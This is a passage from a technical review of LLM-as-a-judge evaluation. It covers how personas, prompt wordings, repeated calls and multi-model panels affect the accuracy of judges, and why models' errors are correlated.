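The evidence for this is thin. Qwen3.5 agreed with itself across prompts in 92% of cases and with Gemini in 90%, a two-point difference well within the margin of error for 300 conversations. Qwen3.5 differs clearly only from Grok. The team changed only the format and the order of reasoning, not the description of the task. They also didn't rerun the original prompt to see how many labels would have changed anyway, so the 8% of changed labels includes ordinary noise. Yagubyan's two judges agreed slightly less often than any of these, but on pairs that were deliberately close.

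Agreement among judges doesn't show that they are right, and this comparison had no human labels to check them against. The team chose Qwen3.5 as its regular judge because it was cheap and agreed well with the others. Choosing by agreement would also favor a judge that shares the others' mistakes.

Disagreement between models can still be useful, because it often points to a flaw in the criterion. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six models label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions, using an early version of a codebook, the document that defines each label. For each remark they measured how far the models' votes were spread out:

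$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

Here *n* is the number of models and *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of them that chose label *c*. *D* is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when each chooses a different label. If ties aren't allowed, a pairwise verdict has only two possible values, so *D* for six models can't exceed 0.39, its value for a three-three split.

The team used these scores to decide which cases to show to human experts. In the most successful version, the experts labeled the disputed remarks and explained their reasons, and a model rewrote the codebook from the explanations. The models then matched the experts' labels on a separate test set 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% when they used the codebook that the experts had developed over six months of meetings. Two automatic methods for improving the instructions without expert labels did worse than the original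 codebook. When judges disagree because the criterion is unclear, a majority vote produces a verdict but doesn't establish what the criterion should mean.

### Does an expert role make a judge more accurate?

People give a judge a persona to make it more accurate (for example, by telling it that it is an experienced mathematics teacher), to control how strict it is, or to make it answer as a particular person or group would. In the last case, a good judge also reproduces the mistakes that person or group would make.

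There is little direct evidence on how expert roles affect judges. In a preliminary test, He, Zhou and colleagues found that agreement between labels depended more on the model than on the expert persona. Two experts played by one model tended to agree more than two models playing the same expert. The team therefore built its group of six from different companies' models, which gave more varied labels. These labels were again for single remarks, not pairwise comparisons.

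*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o mini's answers to 1,140 questions with and without expert roles such as cardiologist or economist. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5. In the version that chose roles most carefully, the grade for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92 and the grade for clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. The average over all six criteria hardly changed (4.39 without a role and 4.38 with one). If roles affect judging in a similar way, an expert persona might make a judge value depth more and clarity less. That would change its verdicts on pairs where one answer is deeper and the other clearer, but not necessarily improve them.

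*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a pairwise test. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides of a claim about COVID-19, and a judge decided whether the claim was true or false. The verdict is on a single claim, but the judge has to side with one of the two debaters.

The experiment first used 68 human judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half skeptical of those views. The team then had GPT-4o judge the same claims under personas built from these people's age, gender, education, location, politics and beliefs about the virus. Without a persona, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the people (70.1%). With personas, it was right 77.3% of the time, or 78.5% if the debaters also knew the persona and could adapt their arguments to it.

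This large gain is hard to explain. A description of a layperson, especially one who doubts the scientific consensus, shouldn't help a model evaluate a medical claim. The experiment didn't include an irrelevant persona, so it can't show whether the content of the personas produced the gain or whether any added text would have. It also tested only one family of personas, played by one model from 2024, on 121 claims.

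In the debates, personas didn't make the judge more like the people it was imitating. GPT-4o agreed with the corresponding human judge on 67.9% of claims without a persona and on 66.1% with one. But when a single adviser argued for one side and was correct half of the time, personas raised agreement from 52.2%, about chance level, to 64.7%. Rahman and colleagues suggest that hearing both sides already leads the judge toward the decisions people make, so a persona adds little. The debate result is more relevant to pairwise judging, because a pairwise judge also sees both alternatives.

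### Strict and lenient judges

Personas that set a standard can have much larger effects, but only on some models. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, on a simple grading task. The judge received a question, a correct reference answer and a student model's solution, and marked the solution as correct or incorrect, so it assessed one item rather than comparing two. Each setting covered 64,824 solutions, so even differences of half a point are unlikely to be chance.

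The team gave six personas to five of the judges. The lenient persona told the judge to award partial credit and forgive errors. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts with no persona, with the lenient persona and with the strict persona, both when the judge answered immediately and when it reasoned first.

| Judge (parameters) | Immediate: none | Lenient | Strict | Reasoning: none | Lenient | Strict |
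|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 86.8 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 83.7 | 81.3 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 87.6 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3 (14 billion) | 89.5 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 89.6 | 89.3 | 89.8 | 87.2 | 85.9 | 87.3 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) | 88.2 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 87.6 | 86.5 | 75.7 |

A model's family seems to affect its sensitivity to personas at least as much as its size does. Llama 3.1 dropped ten points under the lenient persona when it answered immediately, while the larger Qwen3 dropped a tenth of a point. The smallest Qwen3 in the table, with half as many parameters as Llama, gained two points under the same persona. Reasoning first had no consistent effect. It made Phi-4-mini far more sensitive to personas, with a drop of 12 points under the strict one. It made Llama and the smaller Qwen3 less sensitive.

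Laddha and colleagues treat the personas as attacks, and judges whose verdicts don't change as robust. This makes sense for their task, since whether an answer is wrong doesn't depend on how lenient the grader is. But Llama was arguably doing what the persona asked when it accepted flawed solutions. When the goal is to sample a range of viewpoints, as in opinion fuzzing, unchanging verdicts are a problem. If a judge gives the same verdicts whether it plays a lenient grader or a strict one, ten personas provide little more information than one.

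A change of strictness should also matter less in pairwise judging. Suppose a judge would give two answers the scores *s*₁ and *s*₂, and a lenient persona adds the same amount *c* to both. The difference is

$$(s_1 + c) - (s_2 + c) = s_1 - s_2$$

so the same answer wins. The persona can change the verdict only if it affects the two answers differently. Leniency sometimes will. If one answer is correct and the other has an error, a judge that forgives the error narrows the gap between them, and a clear win may become a near-tie. We would expect a lenient persona to matter most for pairs that differ in correctness and least for pairs that differ in style, but the grading experiment can't test this.

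### Can a persona stand in for a group?

Personas are also used to estimate what a particular group of people would think without asking them. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared such estimates with 43,402 ratings by 971 annotators who had reported their gender, age, race and education. The annotators had rated tweets for intimacy, Reddit comments for offensiveness or work emails for politeness, always on a five-point scale. In the study, 23 open-weight models rated the same texts, first without a persona and then with a profile that named one or two of these four characteristics. The study did not include pairwise comparisons.

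People within a group disagree, so the team compared the distribution of a group's ratings with the probabilities the model gave to the five options. They measured the average distance, in steps on the scale, that ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They then divided this distance by four, the largest possible value, and subtracted the result from 1 to get a similarity score between 0 and 1.

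Even without a persona, most of the judges matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones, and annotators with a college degree better than those with less or more education. They matched men and women about equally well.

Adding a profile had little effect on average for the 12 instruction-tuned models, the kind people normally use as judges. Five came closer to the groups they were told to represent, two didn't change and five moved away. But the effect differed consistently by group. Profiles brought these judges slightly closer to White annotators and to men, and took them further from Black and Asian annotators and from women.

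The profiles did the most harm on offensiveness ratings. Telling the model to answer as a Black person lowered its similarity with Black annotators by 0.074, putting its ratings 0.3 of a step further off than with no profile. With the profile of a Black woman, the similarity fell by 0.087. No minority profile lowered the similarity on politeness ratings.

The profiles shifted the models' ratings too far or in the wrong direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated the comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but the Black profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above the average, yet the female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. For politeness, Asian annotators gave lower ratings than average, but the Asian profile raised the models' ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile activates a stereotype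 of how the group would react. When a profile brought a model's ratings closer to the group's, it was mostly because the ratings had been too low for everyone and the profile happened to raise them.

By contrast, ten of the 11 base models, which have had no instruction tuning, came closer to the named groups on average, although they matched them less well to begin with. The team therefore suspects that instruction tuning causes the uneven effect. Larger models matched people better overall but gained no more from the profiles than small ones did.

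These results are a good reason not to use demographic personas as a substitute for people from the group. It is less certain how far the results apply to pairwise comparisons. If a persona makes every comment seem more offensive by the same amount, the comparison between two comments doesn't change, just as with leniency. But a stereotype may well affect some comments more than others, such as those that mention race or gender, which could change the verdict on a pair.

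### Learning from one person's past choices

A model might imitate someone better if it saw that person's past judgments. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PersonaJudge*. They had 32 trained annotators compare pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness, with "neutral" as a third option, and collected 4,200 verdicts. For each annotator and criterion, they set aside 40 verdicts as possible examples for the prompt and tried to predict the other 60.

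A judge with no information about the annotator correctly predicted 45.2% of the verdicts on harmlessness and 49.6% on helpfulness, where random guessing gets 33%. Adding one to eight of the annotator's own verdicts to the prompt, in some versions with extra information, raised accuracy to an average of 48.0% on harmlessness and 51.0% on helpfulness across all models and settings.

Accuracy was highest, averaging 50.5% and 53.7%, when the prompts also included the annotators' spoken explanations of their choices, recorded while they watched a replay of their own session. Adding records of what the annotators had clicked on and how long they had looked at it lowered accuracy below that of the verdicts alone. Explanations took about five times as long to collect.

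The largest improvement was 9.9 points, from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained examples. The same combination gained 5.8 points on helpfulness. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because the team picked the combination from 64 after seeing the results on the same test pairs.

The examples carry some information about the individual. When the team replaced them with another annotator's examples, accuracy was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness. But this information is limited. A program that ignores the text and always predicts the annotator's most frequent answer did about as well as the average PersonaJudge setting. It was two points better on harmlessness and four points worse on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically reliable.

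The hardest test is the set of pairs, about a fifth of the total, where an annotator disagreed with the majority, since these are the cases where information about the individual should help. The judges predicted the annotator's verdict in 37% of these cases for harmlessness and 36% for helpfulness. The team points out that always following the majority would get none of them right, but random guessing would get 33%, so the judges had little ability to predict when or how a person would depart from the consensus.

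Some annotators were much easier to predict than others. On helpfulness, those who chose "neutral" more often were harder to predict (a correlation of −0.89 between the share of neutral verdicts and accuracy). The habit seems to belong to the person, because among the ten annotators who judged both criteria, those who chose "neutral" more often on one also tended to do so on the other (a correlation of 0.73). A judge that has to name a winner can't reproduce these neutral verdicts.

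Examples of past choices look more promising than demographic profiles, since on average they brought the judge's answers closer to the person's, while profiles often moved them further away. But the two experiments used different tasks and measures, and He, Qi and colleagues compared their method mainly with a judge that had no persona. A fair comparison would give one judge a person's written profile and another that person's past verdicts, then test both on the same pairs.

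## Does sampling across wordings, models and personas improve the judgement?

Sampling usually brings a judge closer to human opinion, but for pairwise verdicts the measured gain is small. In the largest test against human votes, averaging over five wordings and three models raised agreement from 68.3% to 69.6%. Ratings improved more than pairwise verdicts did. Whether adding personas helps is still mostly untested.

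### The opinion fuzzing proposal

*Opinion fuzzing*, a 2025 post on the forums LessWrong and EA Forum, proposes asking several models the same question, in 4 to 20 wordings and under several personas, and studying how the answers differ. An analyst would check how much the models agree, how much each wording shifts the answer, whether an expert persona leans differently from a skeptical one, and which combinations produce odd answers.

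The post illustrates this with a forecast of whether US solar capacity will exceed 500 gigawatts by 2030. A single call to Claude might return 65%. The full procedure combines 20 wordings, five models and four personas (such as an energy policy analyst and a climate technology investor), for 400 calls in total. In the invented results, the median is 62% and the answers range from 35% to 85%, apart from four outliers above 90%. Asking whether the target is "achievable" adds about 12 points, and GPT-5 playing the policy analyst gives only about 45%. After adjusting for such patterns, the person interpreting the results settles on 55% to 65%.

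The final estimate hardly differs from the single answer, so most of the benefit in this example is knowing how much the answer depends on the set-up. The adjustment is the weakest step, because finding that one wording gives answers 12 points higher than the others doesn't show which wording is closer to the truth.

At late-2025 prices, 400 short calls cost about $3.80 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.11 with DeepSeek V3.2. That is cheap for one important decision, and the post recommends the method for high-stakes decisions but not for quick checks. Ranking models on a thousand pairs, at 400 calls each, would cost $3,800 with Opus, and more if the answers are long, since the estimate is based on only about 500 words of input. The post also suggests an adaptive version, in which a model makes 50 calls to get a broad sample, looks for anomalies and then designs 300 more calls to investigate them.

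The main precedent comes from AI forecasting tournaments on Metaculus. The top performer in the last quarter of 2024 ran GPT-4o three times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet five times, dropped the two most extreme forecasts and averaged the other six. A later winner combined five calls to three models. In a survey, 76% of prize winners said they repeated calls and took a mean or median, but this figure is hard to interpret without the equivalent for entrants who didn't win prizes. An analysis of a 2025 tournament is better evidence, because it found that aggregation had the second-largest positive effect on performance. These examples involve different models and repeated calls, so they don't support varying the wording or the persona.

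Varying the wording has a precedent in benchmark testing. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) samples rewordings that keep a question's meaning and reports both the mean and the variance of a model's score. Personas have less support. The post says they may not reproduce real disagreements among experts and need testing before they become a core part of the method. It also warns that models with similar training make correlated errors, so when none of them can answer correctly, they may all agree on a wrong answer.

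### What an average removes

The sum of effects from the first section shows how much averaging can achieve. Leave the persona fixed and ignore its effect for now. When model *i* judges a pair under wording *j*, the error in its log-odds is

$$b + m_i + w_j + e_{ij}$$

where *b* is the shared bias, *m* the model effect, *w* the wording effect and *e* the noise. Suppose *M* models each judge the pair once under each of *W* wordings, and we average the results. If the model effects, wording effects and noise are independent of one another and average zero, the cross terms disappear when we square the error, and

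$$E[\text{error}^2] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma_m^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{MW}$$

Each σ is the standard deviation of one effect. The noise term shrinks fastest because each call draws new noise. The model term shrinks only when we add models, because a model's tendency to favor one answer persists under a new wording. Averaging over more calls, wordings, models or personas does not reduce *b*.

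For example, suppose the shared bias is 0.5, enough to turn an even split into 62%, and the standard deviations are 0.6 for models, 0.3 for wordings and 0.4 for noise. The expected squared error of one call is then 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.86, and the typical error is its square root, 0.93. The table compares this with several ways of using 20 calls.

| Design | Expected squared error | Typical error |
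|---|---|---|
| One call | 0.860 | 0.93 |
| One model, one wording, 20 repeats | 0.708 | 0.84 |
| One model, 20 wordings | 0.623 | 0.79 |
| 20 models, one wording | 0.366 | 0.60 |
| Five models, the same four wordings for each | 0.353 | 0.59 |
| Five models, four different wordings for each | 0.335 | 0.58 |
| Unlimited models and wordings | 0.250 | 0.50 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few models. With five models and 20 wordings, 400 calls would bring the typical error to 0.57, about 0.02 lower than the first 20 calls would. Giving each model its own wordings is slightly better than reusing the same four, and it takes no extra calls. But reusing them makes it easier to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the wording, which matters to someone who wants to study the variation as well as average it.

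Averaging can reduce the error and still produce fewer correct verdicts. Suppose the first answer is better by 0.6, the shared bias of 0.5 favors the second, and the other errors follow a bell curve. A single call favors the first answer 55% of the time, and the average over five models and four wordings favors it 62% of the time. If the first answer is better by only 0.4, the bias is larger than the difference in quality, and averaging lowers the figure from 45% to 38%.

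Two of the simplifications make averaging look more effective than it is. The formula uses log-odds, but a judge returns only a letter, so in practice one often has to average votes, which carry less information. The formula also treats the models as independent, but real models share errors, so five of them count for fewer than five independent votes, as the next section explains.

### Repeating the same call

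The easiest way to collect more verdicts is to run the same prompt again. Yagubyan drew random samples from the 50 verdicts on each question and checked how often the sample's majority matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched 86.6% of the time, three verdicts about 90%, 11 verdicts 95% and 20 verdicts about 97%.

These averages combine two very different groups. On the 14 questions with an average flip rate below 10%, three votes were enough to reach 95%. On the other 15 questions, it took 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 were too few for 95%. This difference is expected because extra votes are less effective on close pairs, where the judge's choices are more evenly split. If a judge picks the first answer 90% of the time, a majority of three votes will pick it 97% of the time. If it picks the first answer 60% of the time, a majority of three votes will pick it 65% of the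 time, and a majority of 11 only 75%.

Yagubyan calls a verdict incorrect if it differs from the majority of 50 votes, and estimates that a benchmark of 100 questions would have about 14 incorrect verdicts with one vote per question and 5 with 11. But the experiment had no human labels, so the majority shows only which answer the judge usually picks. If a judge picks the worse answer 60% of the time, a single vote is right 40% of the time and a majority of 11 votes is right 25% of the time.

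Repeating calls also helps little when the judge is already consistent. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) tested a Khan Academy prompt for scoring conversations against a set of criteria. It ran three GPT models and Gemini 3 Flash Preview at temperature 1, with up to seven calls per score. Going from one call to seven improved kappa by at most 0.02, and the overall gain in accuracy wasn't statistically significant. Repeated calls already agreed with a kappa of 0.89 to 0.97, so there was almost no noise to remove, and the remaining errors were mostly ones the model made every time.

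When a judge gives scores, averaging them keeps more information than counting wins. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) requests eight scores for each answer in a single call and chooses the answer with the highest mean. This is convenient, but it reduces only the noise term in the formula above.

### Messing's method for finding the variation

The best design depends on how large each source of variation is, and Messing offers a way to measure this before spending the whole budget. A small pilot study runs every item under every wording and every judge, with several repeats. A statistical model then splits the variance into parts for items, wordings, judges, their interactions and noise. To predict the error of a larger study, one divides each part by the number of things it will average over. For the mean score of *N* items, the main terms are

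$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{wording}}^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{item×judge}}^2}{NM} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{wording×judge}}^2}{WM}$$

plus smaller terms for other interactions and noise. An item-by-judge effect means that judges disagree about particular items, while a judge effect means that one is stricter than another on everything.

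Messing applied this to AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots give unsafe answers. Three judges labeled 141 answers from four chatbots as safe or unsafe. The table shows what contributed to the uncertainty in the overall share of safe answers.

| Source | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Differences in strictness between judges | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
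| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| A wording affecting some judges differently from others | 12.4% |
| Wording on its own | Under 0.5% |
| Noise between repeats | Under 0.5% |

Rewording moved the judges in different directions and had almost no effect common to all of them. Averaging over several wordings can therefore still help, though adding judges also reduces this interaction between wording and judge. The three terms that involve judges make up 73% of the total.

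Noise looks negligible here because it averages out over 141 items, but it matters more for a single label. In an earlier version of the paper, Messing split the variance of individual labels, leaving aside differences in overall strictness. Disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for 44%, noise and other unexplained variation for 28%, and wordings that affected particular items for 4%. These figures, not the ones in the table, apply when deciding whether a single answer is safe.

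The same earlier version suggests that adding judges helps pairwise comparisons more than ratings. Three judges assessed the political ideology of 150 texts or pairs of texts, with 54,000 calls for each method. Differences between judges accounted for about 14% of the variance in ratings but half of the variance in pairwise verdicts. Using one judge instead of three would have raised the variance of the average by 23% for ratings and 101% for pairwise verdicts. Some of this disagreement may reflect position bias, which was stronger in some models than in others.

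Messing then compared the projected precision and cost of 360 possible designs for the safety benchmark. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using three judges, five wordings and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the single-call design and reduced the error by only another 5%. Labeling fewer items with more judges reduced the error by 9% without increasing the budget.

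All these figures describe how precisely a study measures the judges' average opinion, not whether that opinion is right. The same applies to a test of the method's confidence intervals on Chatbot Arena data. With 2,000 matches, ordinary intervals from one judge and one wording contained the target value 78% of the time, while Messing's did so at least 95% of the time. But the target was the average of the same three judges and five wordings, so a bias they all shared wouldn't have counted as an error.

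### Does the average agree better with people?

The strongest evidence comes from Messing, who compared judges' choices with human visitors' votes in 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches. Three judges assessed each match under five wordings, once by comparing the two answers and once by rating each from 1 to 5. The table shows how often their choices matched the human vote, excluding ties.

| Method | One judge, one wording | Average of 15 | Gain |
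|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 68.3% | 69.6% | 1.3 points |
| Separate ratings | 67.0% | 72.5% | 5.5 points |

For pairwise judging, making 15 times as many calls improved the outcome in at most about 60 matches. Ratings gained more, starting slightly behind the pairwise verdicts and finishing ahead of them after averaging. This is probably because a single judge often gives both answers the same whole number, or numbers only one point apart, while an average of 15 ratings can show smaller differences.

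The ceiling in this test is well below 100%, because each match has only one human vote and people often disagree. The gains may understate how much closer the average came to a typical person's preference. But noise in the votes affects both methods equally, so it can't explain why pairwise verdicts gained so little. A bias shared by the judges would explain it, and so would the judges already agreeing on most pairs.

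Messing's earlier version includes a smaller test with better human labels. Nine people and three model judges classified 50 chatbot responses to prompts about state institutions as propaganda or not. Single combinations of judge, wording and temperature matched the human majority 76.3% of the time on average. The combined verdict matched it 80.2% of the time and beat a randomly chosen combination in 73% of draws. Combining verdicts improved agreement, as expected, but the gain amounts to about two responses out of 50.

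Training a judge on human choices can improve agreement with people more than adding judges does. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human preferences between chatbot answers that contain advertising. Qwen3-8B, a small model trained on human preferences, matched held-out human choices more often than a majority vote of eight models without special training. The eight models apparently differed from the human raters in some shared way, which pooling their votes couldn't remove.

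### Averaging over wordings

Subasic and colleagues also tested whether combining their five wordings brings ratings closer to human scores. The table shows correlations with human scores on three datasets. "Over half" means the team used a rating only when more than half of the wordings produced it.

| Dataset | Original wording | Most common rating | Average | Over half | Over half, otherwise average |
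|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Subasic and colleagues recommend the "over half" rule because it has the highest correlations. But it seems to drop the cases where the wordings disagree, which are likely to be the hard ones, so its correlations can't be fairly compared with those of methods that rate every case. Among the methods that rate every case, the plain average was best on two of the three datasets. On those two, taking the most common rating was worse than using the original wording alone. If five wordings give ratings of 2, 2, 4, 5 and 5, the most common rating is a tie between 2 and 5, while the average is 3.6.

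The averages improved on the original wording by 0.05 to 0.12, but the experiment doesn't show that rewording caused the gain. It had no control with five repeated calls under one wording, and the team acknowledges that the improvement may partly come from judging each item several times. If five ratings each correlate 0.42 with human scores and 0.5 with each other, their average correlates 0.54 with the human scores, whatever makes the ratings differ. A fair control would need a higher temperature, because repeated calls at this experiment's near-zero setting would have given almost identical ratings.

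Subasic and colleagues then compared averaging over wordings, over models, and over both. They report that varying the wording gave the most reliable results, and suggest that it may improve robustness more than varying the model does. This seems to contradict Messing, who found that adding judges reduced the variance more than any other change.

### Why the two studies rank the sources differently

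Subasic and colleagues, like Messing, list the choice of model as the largest source of disagreement between judgments, so the contradiction is smaller than it looks. They differ from Messing in what they conclude from this.

Subasic and colleagues don't explain what they mean by reliability in this comparison. If they mean that the combined votes agree with each other, five wordings of one model have an unfair advantage, because all five share that model's preferences. In the worked example above, the model effect stays the same however many wordings one uses. A group of different models would look less reliable by this measure, yet its average would have a smaller error. Only comparing all three options with human scores, at an equal number of calls, could show which is best, and they don't report this.

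The studies also differed in how much they let the wording change. Some of Subasic and colleagues' variants altered the criteria, while Messing required every variant to keep the same task, criteria and answer format. The share of variance due to wording depends on which wordings are allowed, as another of Messing's tests shows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, four wordings accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

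The two studies also measure different things. Messing mainly reports averages over many items, where the effects of rewording on individual ratings largely cancel out. Subasic and colleagues measure agreement on individual ratings, where those effects do not cancel out.

Varying the wording and varying the judge helped about equally when the task was to rank models. Messing estimated how much a developer could raise a model's Chatbot Arena rating by submitting 27 variants and publishing only the best result. With one judge and one wording, the expected gain was 56 points. Averaging over five wordings with a single judge reduced it to 46, and so did averaging over three judges with a single wording. Doing both reduced it to 32. The three judges needed fewer calls than the five wordings, which favors varying the judge first. But each call to a new judge can also use a new wording, so there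 is little reason to choose between them.

### Spending a limited number of calls

Messing recommends a pilot of at least 30 items, three wordings and five repeats, which takes about 450 calls for one judge. In the ideology study, a pilot with three judges and three temperatures cost $16, compared with $75 for the full study. The variance projected from the pilot was within 6% of the full result for pairwise verdicts and 25% too low for ratings. The pilot ranked the sources of variance correctly for both. Its data were part of the full study, which makes this a somewhat easy test.

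Repeating the same prompt is often the worst way to use a limited number of model calls. On MMLU, asking each question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the calls for new questions and then for new wordings. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) recommends far more repetition because its goal is to estimate how often a model contradicts itself, which is impossible without repeats. It recommends that the number of prompts and the number of repeats both grow as the square root of the total number of calls, so 400 calls could mean about 20 prompts with 20 repeats each.

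Using more calls for uncertain cases also makes sense. In Subasic and colleagues' rating tasks, 38% of items had a majority after three wordings, another 21% reached one only after all five, and 41% never did. The team trained a small classifier to predict when the first rating would match the majority, so only the other items needed more calls. They estimate that this reduces the average from five calls per item to two while recovering 86% of the decisions.

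The estimate is too optimistic for ratings because it assumes that the first rating is always stable. In these tasks, the first rating matched the majority only 44% of the time. With that figure and the classifier's reported error rates, the average is about three calls, a saving of 40% rather than the paper's 60%. Pairwise judging has a simpler option, which is to plan for five votes and stop if the first three agree, since the remaining two can't change the result.

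### Do personas add anything?

None of these experiments compares an average over models and wordings with and without personas. Laddha and colleagues report each persona's effect on accuracy separately and don't combine the verdicts. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026) builds a panel of personas to evaluate user interfaces made by AI. Each persona's rating draws on documented evidence about that persona rather than just a short description. The personas then influence each other's ratings through a model of how opinions spread, so their votes are no longer independent. The panel is meant to represent disagreement among real users and doesn't test whether personas make a verdict more accurate.

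In principle, personas add one more term to the formula, a variance divided by the number of personas. This requires their effects to average to zero, which is doubtful. People choose personas deliberately, and some of the demographic profiles described earlier made models overstate how offensive a group would find a comment. Averaging over such personas would add a new shared bias.

Some of the small judges described earlier hardly responded to personas, which left almost no variation for averaging to remove, and Llama 3.1 became much less accurate under the lenient persona. Personas might still help with questions where reasonable people apply different standards, but a grading task with a correct answer can't show this. A proper test would use pairs with human verdicts and compare the same number of calls to the same models with and without personas.

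### The spread as a warning

The spread of answers can be useful even when the average is hardly better than a single call. In Messing's propaganda test, combining the judges raised accuracy by only about four points, but the classifications that varied most were also the most often wrong. The judges matched the human majority on every response in the third with the least variation, on 78.6% in the middle third, and on 54.6% in the third with the most variation. If people classified that last third instead, the judges would be about 89% accurate on the rest. Each third contains only about 17 responses, so the exact figures are uncertain.

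How to respond also depends on the kind of disagreement. If one judge is stricter than the others on everything, Messing recommends recalibrating or removing it. If judges disagree about particular items, someone should review those items. For pairwise verdicts, it may be best to report a close split as a tie or as undecided, since an eight-to-seven majority looks like a clear win when the counts aren't reported.

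A narrow spread is much weaker evidence that the verdict is right, because judges that share a bias also agree, and adding wordings makes them look more certain without removing the bias. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) avoids this problem by checking the ratings for errors against an outside measure of classroom teaching. It separates the errors that depend on the model or the prompt, which a developer can change, from those that all the models and prompts share.

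## Why do different models make the same mistakes?

A panel pools the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. Panels of different models are less reliable than their size suggests, because the models tend to be wrong about the same items. In the main study of this problem, nine models from seven companies provided about as much information as two independent judges would. Ambiguous items explain part of the overlap in errors. Similar training data and methods probably explain much of the rest, though no experiment has separated the two.

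### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for panels goes back to a theorem about majority votes that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each voter chooses between two options and, independently of the others, has the same probability *p* above one half of being right. Adding voters two at a time to an odd-sized group then makes the majority more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of nine 90% and a majority of 25 about 98%. If *p* is below one half, larger groups do worse.

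The accuracy gained by majority voting depends mostly on the voters being independent. If each voter is right 70% of the time and eight of nine copy the ninth, the majority is also right 70% of the time. Voters can also lose independence without communicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that even secret votes are correlated when the voters have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts. For example, one convincing but dishonest witness can mislead a whole jury. Models that judge separately have the same problem if they learned from much of the same text.

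The jury theorem requires jurors to err independently and to be right more often than wrong, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fundamental tension between these two conditions. If we consider only cases with a dishonest witness, for example, the jurors' remaining errors may well be independent, but each juror is probably wrong more often than right, so a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. Likewise, adding language models as judges helps on items where most models lean the right way and hurts on items that mislead most of them.

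### Counting effective votes

Phi (φ) measures how much two judges' mistakes overlap. It is the correlation between their lists of errors, where each item is marked 1 if the judge is wrong and 0 if it is right. Phi is 0 when the judges are wrong together only as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they are wrong on exactly the same items. If two judges are each wrong on 30% of items, they would both be wrong on 9% of items if their mistakes were independent, and on 17% if φ were 0.39.

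Now take *k* judges whose errors all have variance σ², with correlation φ between every pair. The share of judges that are wrong about an item has variance

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\varphi\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)\varphi\right]$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the judges' individual variances, and the second from the correlations between pairs. With *n* independent judges, the variance would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number of votes:

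$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

When the correlations differ from pair to pair, φ is their average. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average φ of 0.391 for nine judges, which makes them worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Five judges already reach almost 2. As *k* grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, so no panel with this average correlation can exceed about 2.6 effective votes. Because of this correlation, the previous section's error formula overstates the benefit of adding models.

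### Nine judges, four datasets

Kohli's judges included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama 4 models. Three of the four datasets come from ChaosNLI, in which 100 people labeled every item. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses, which is close to a pairwise comparison. Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each of the three, with equal shares of low, medium and high disagreement among the human annotators, and counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the most common human label. The fourth test was fully pairwise and used 1,000 pairs from RewardBench.

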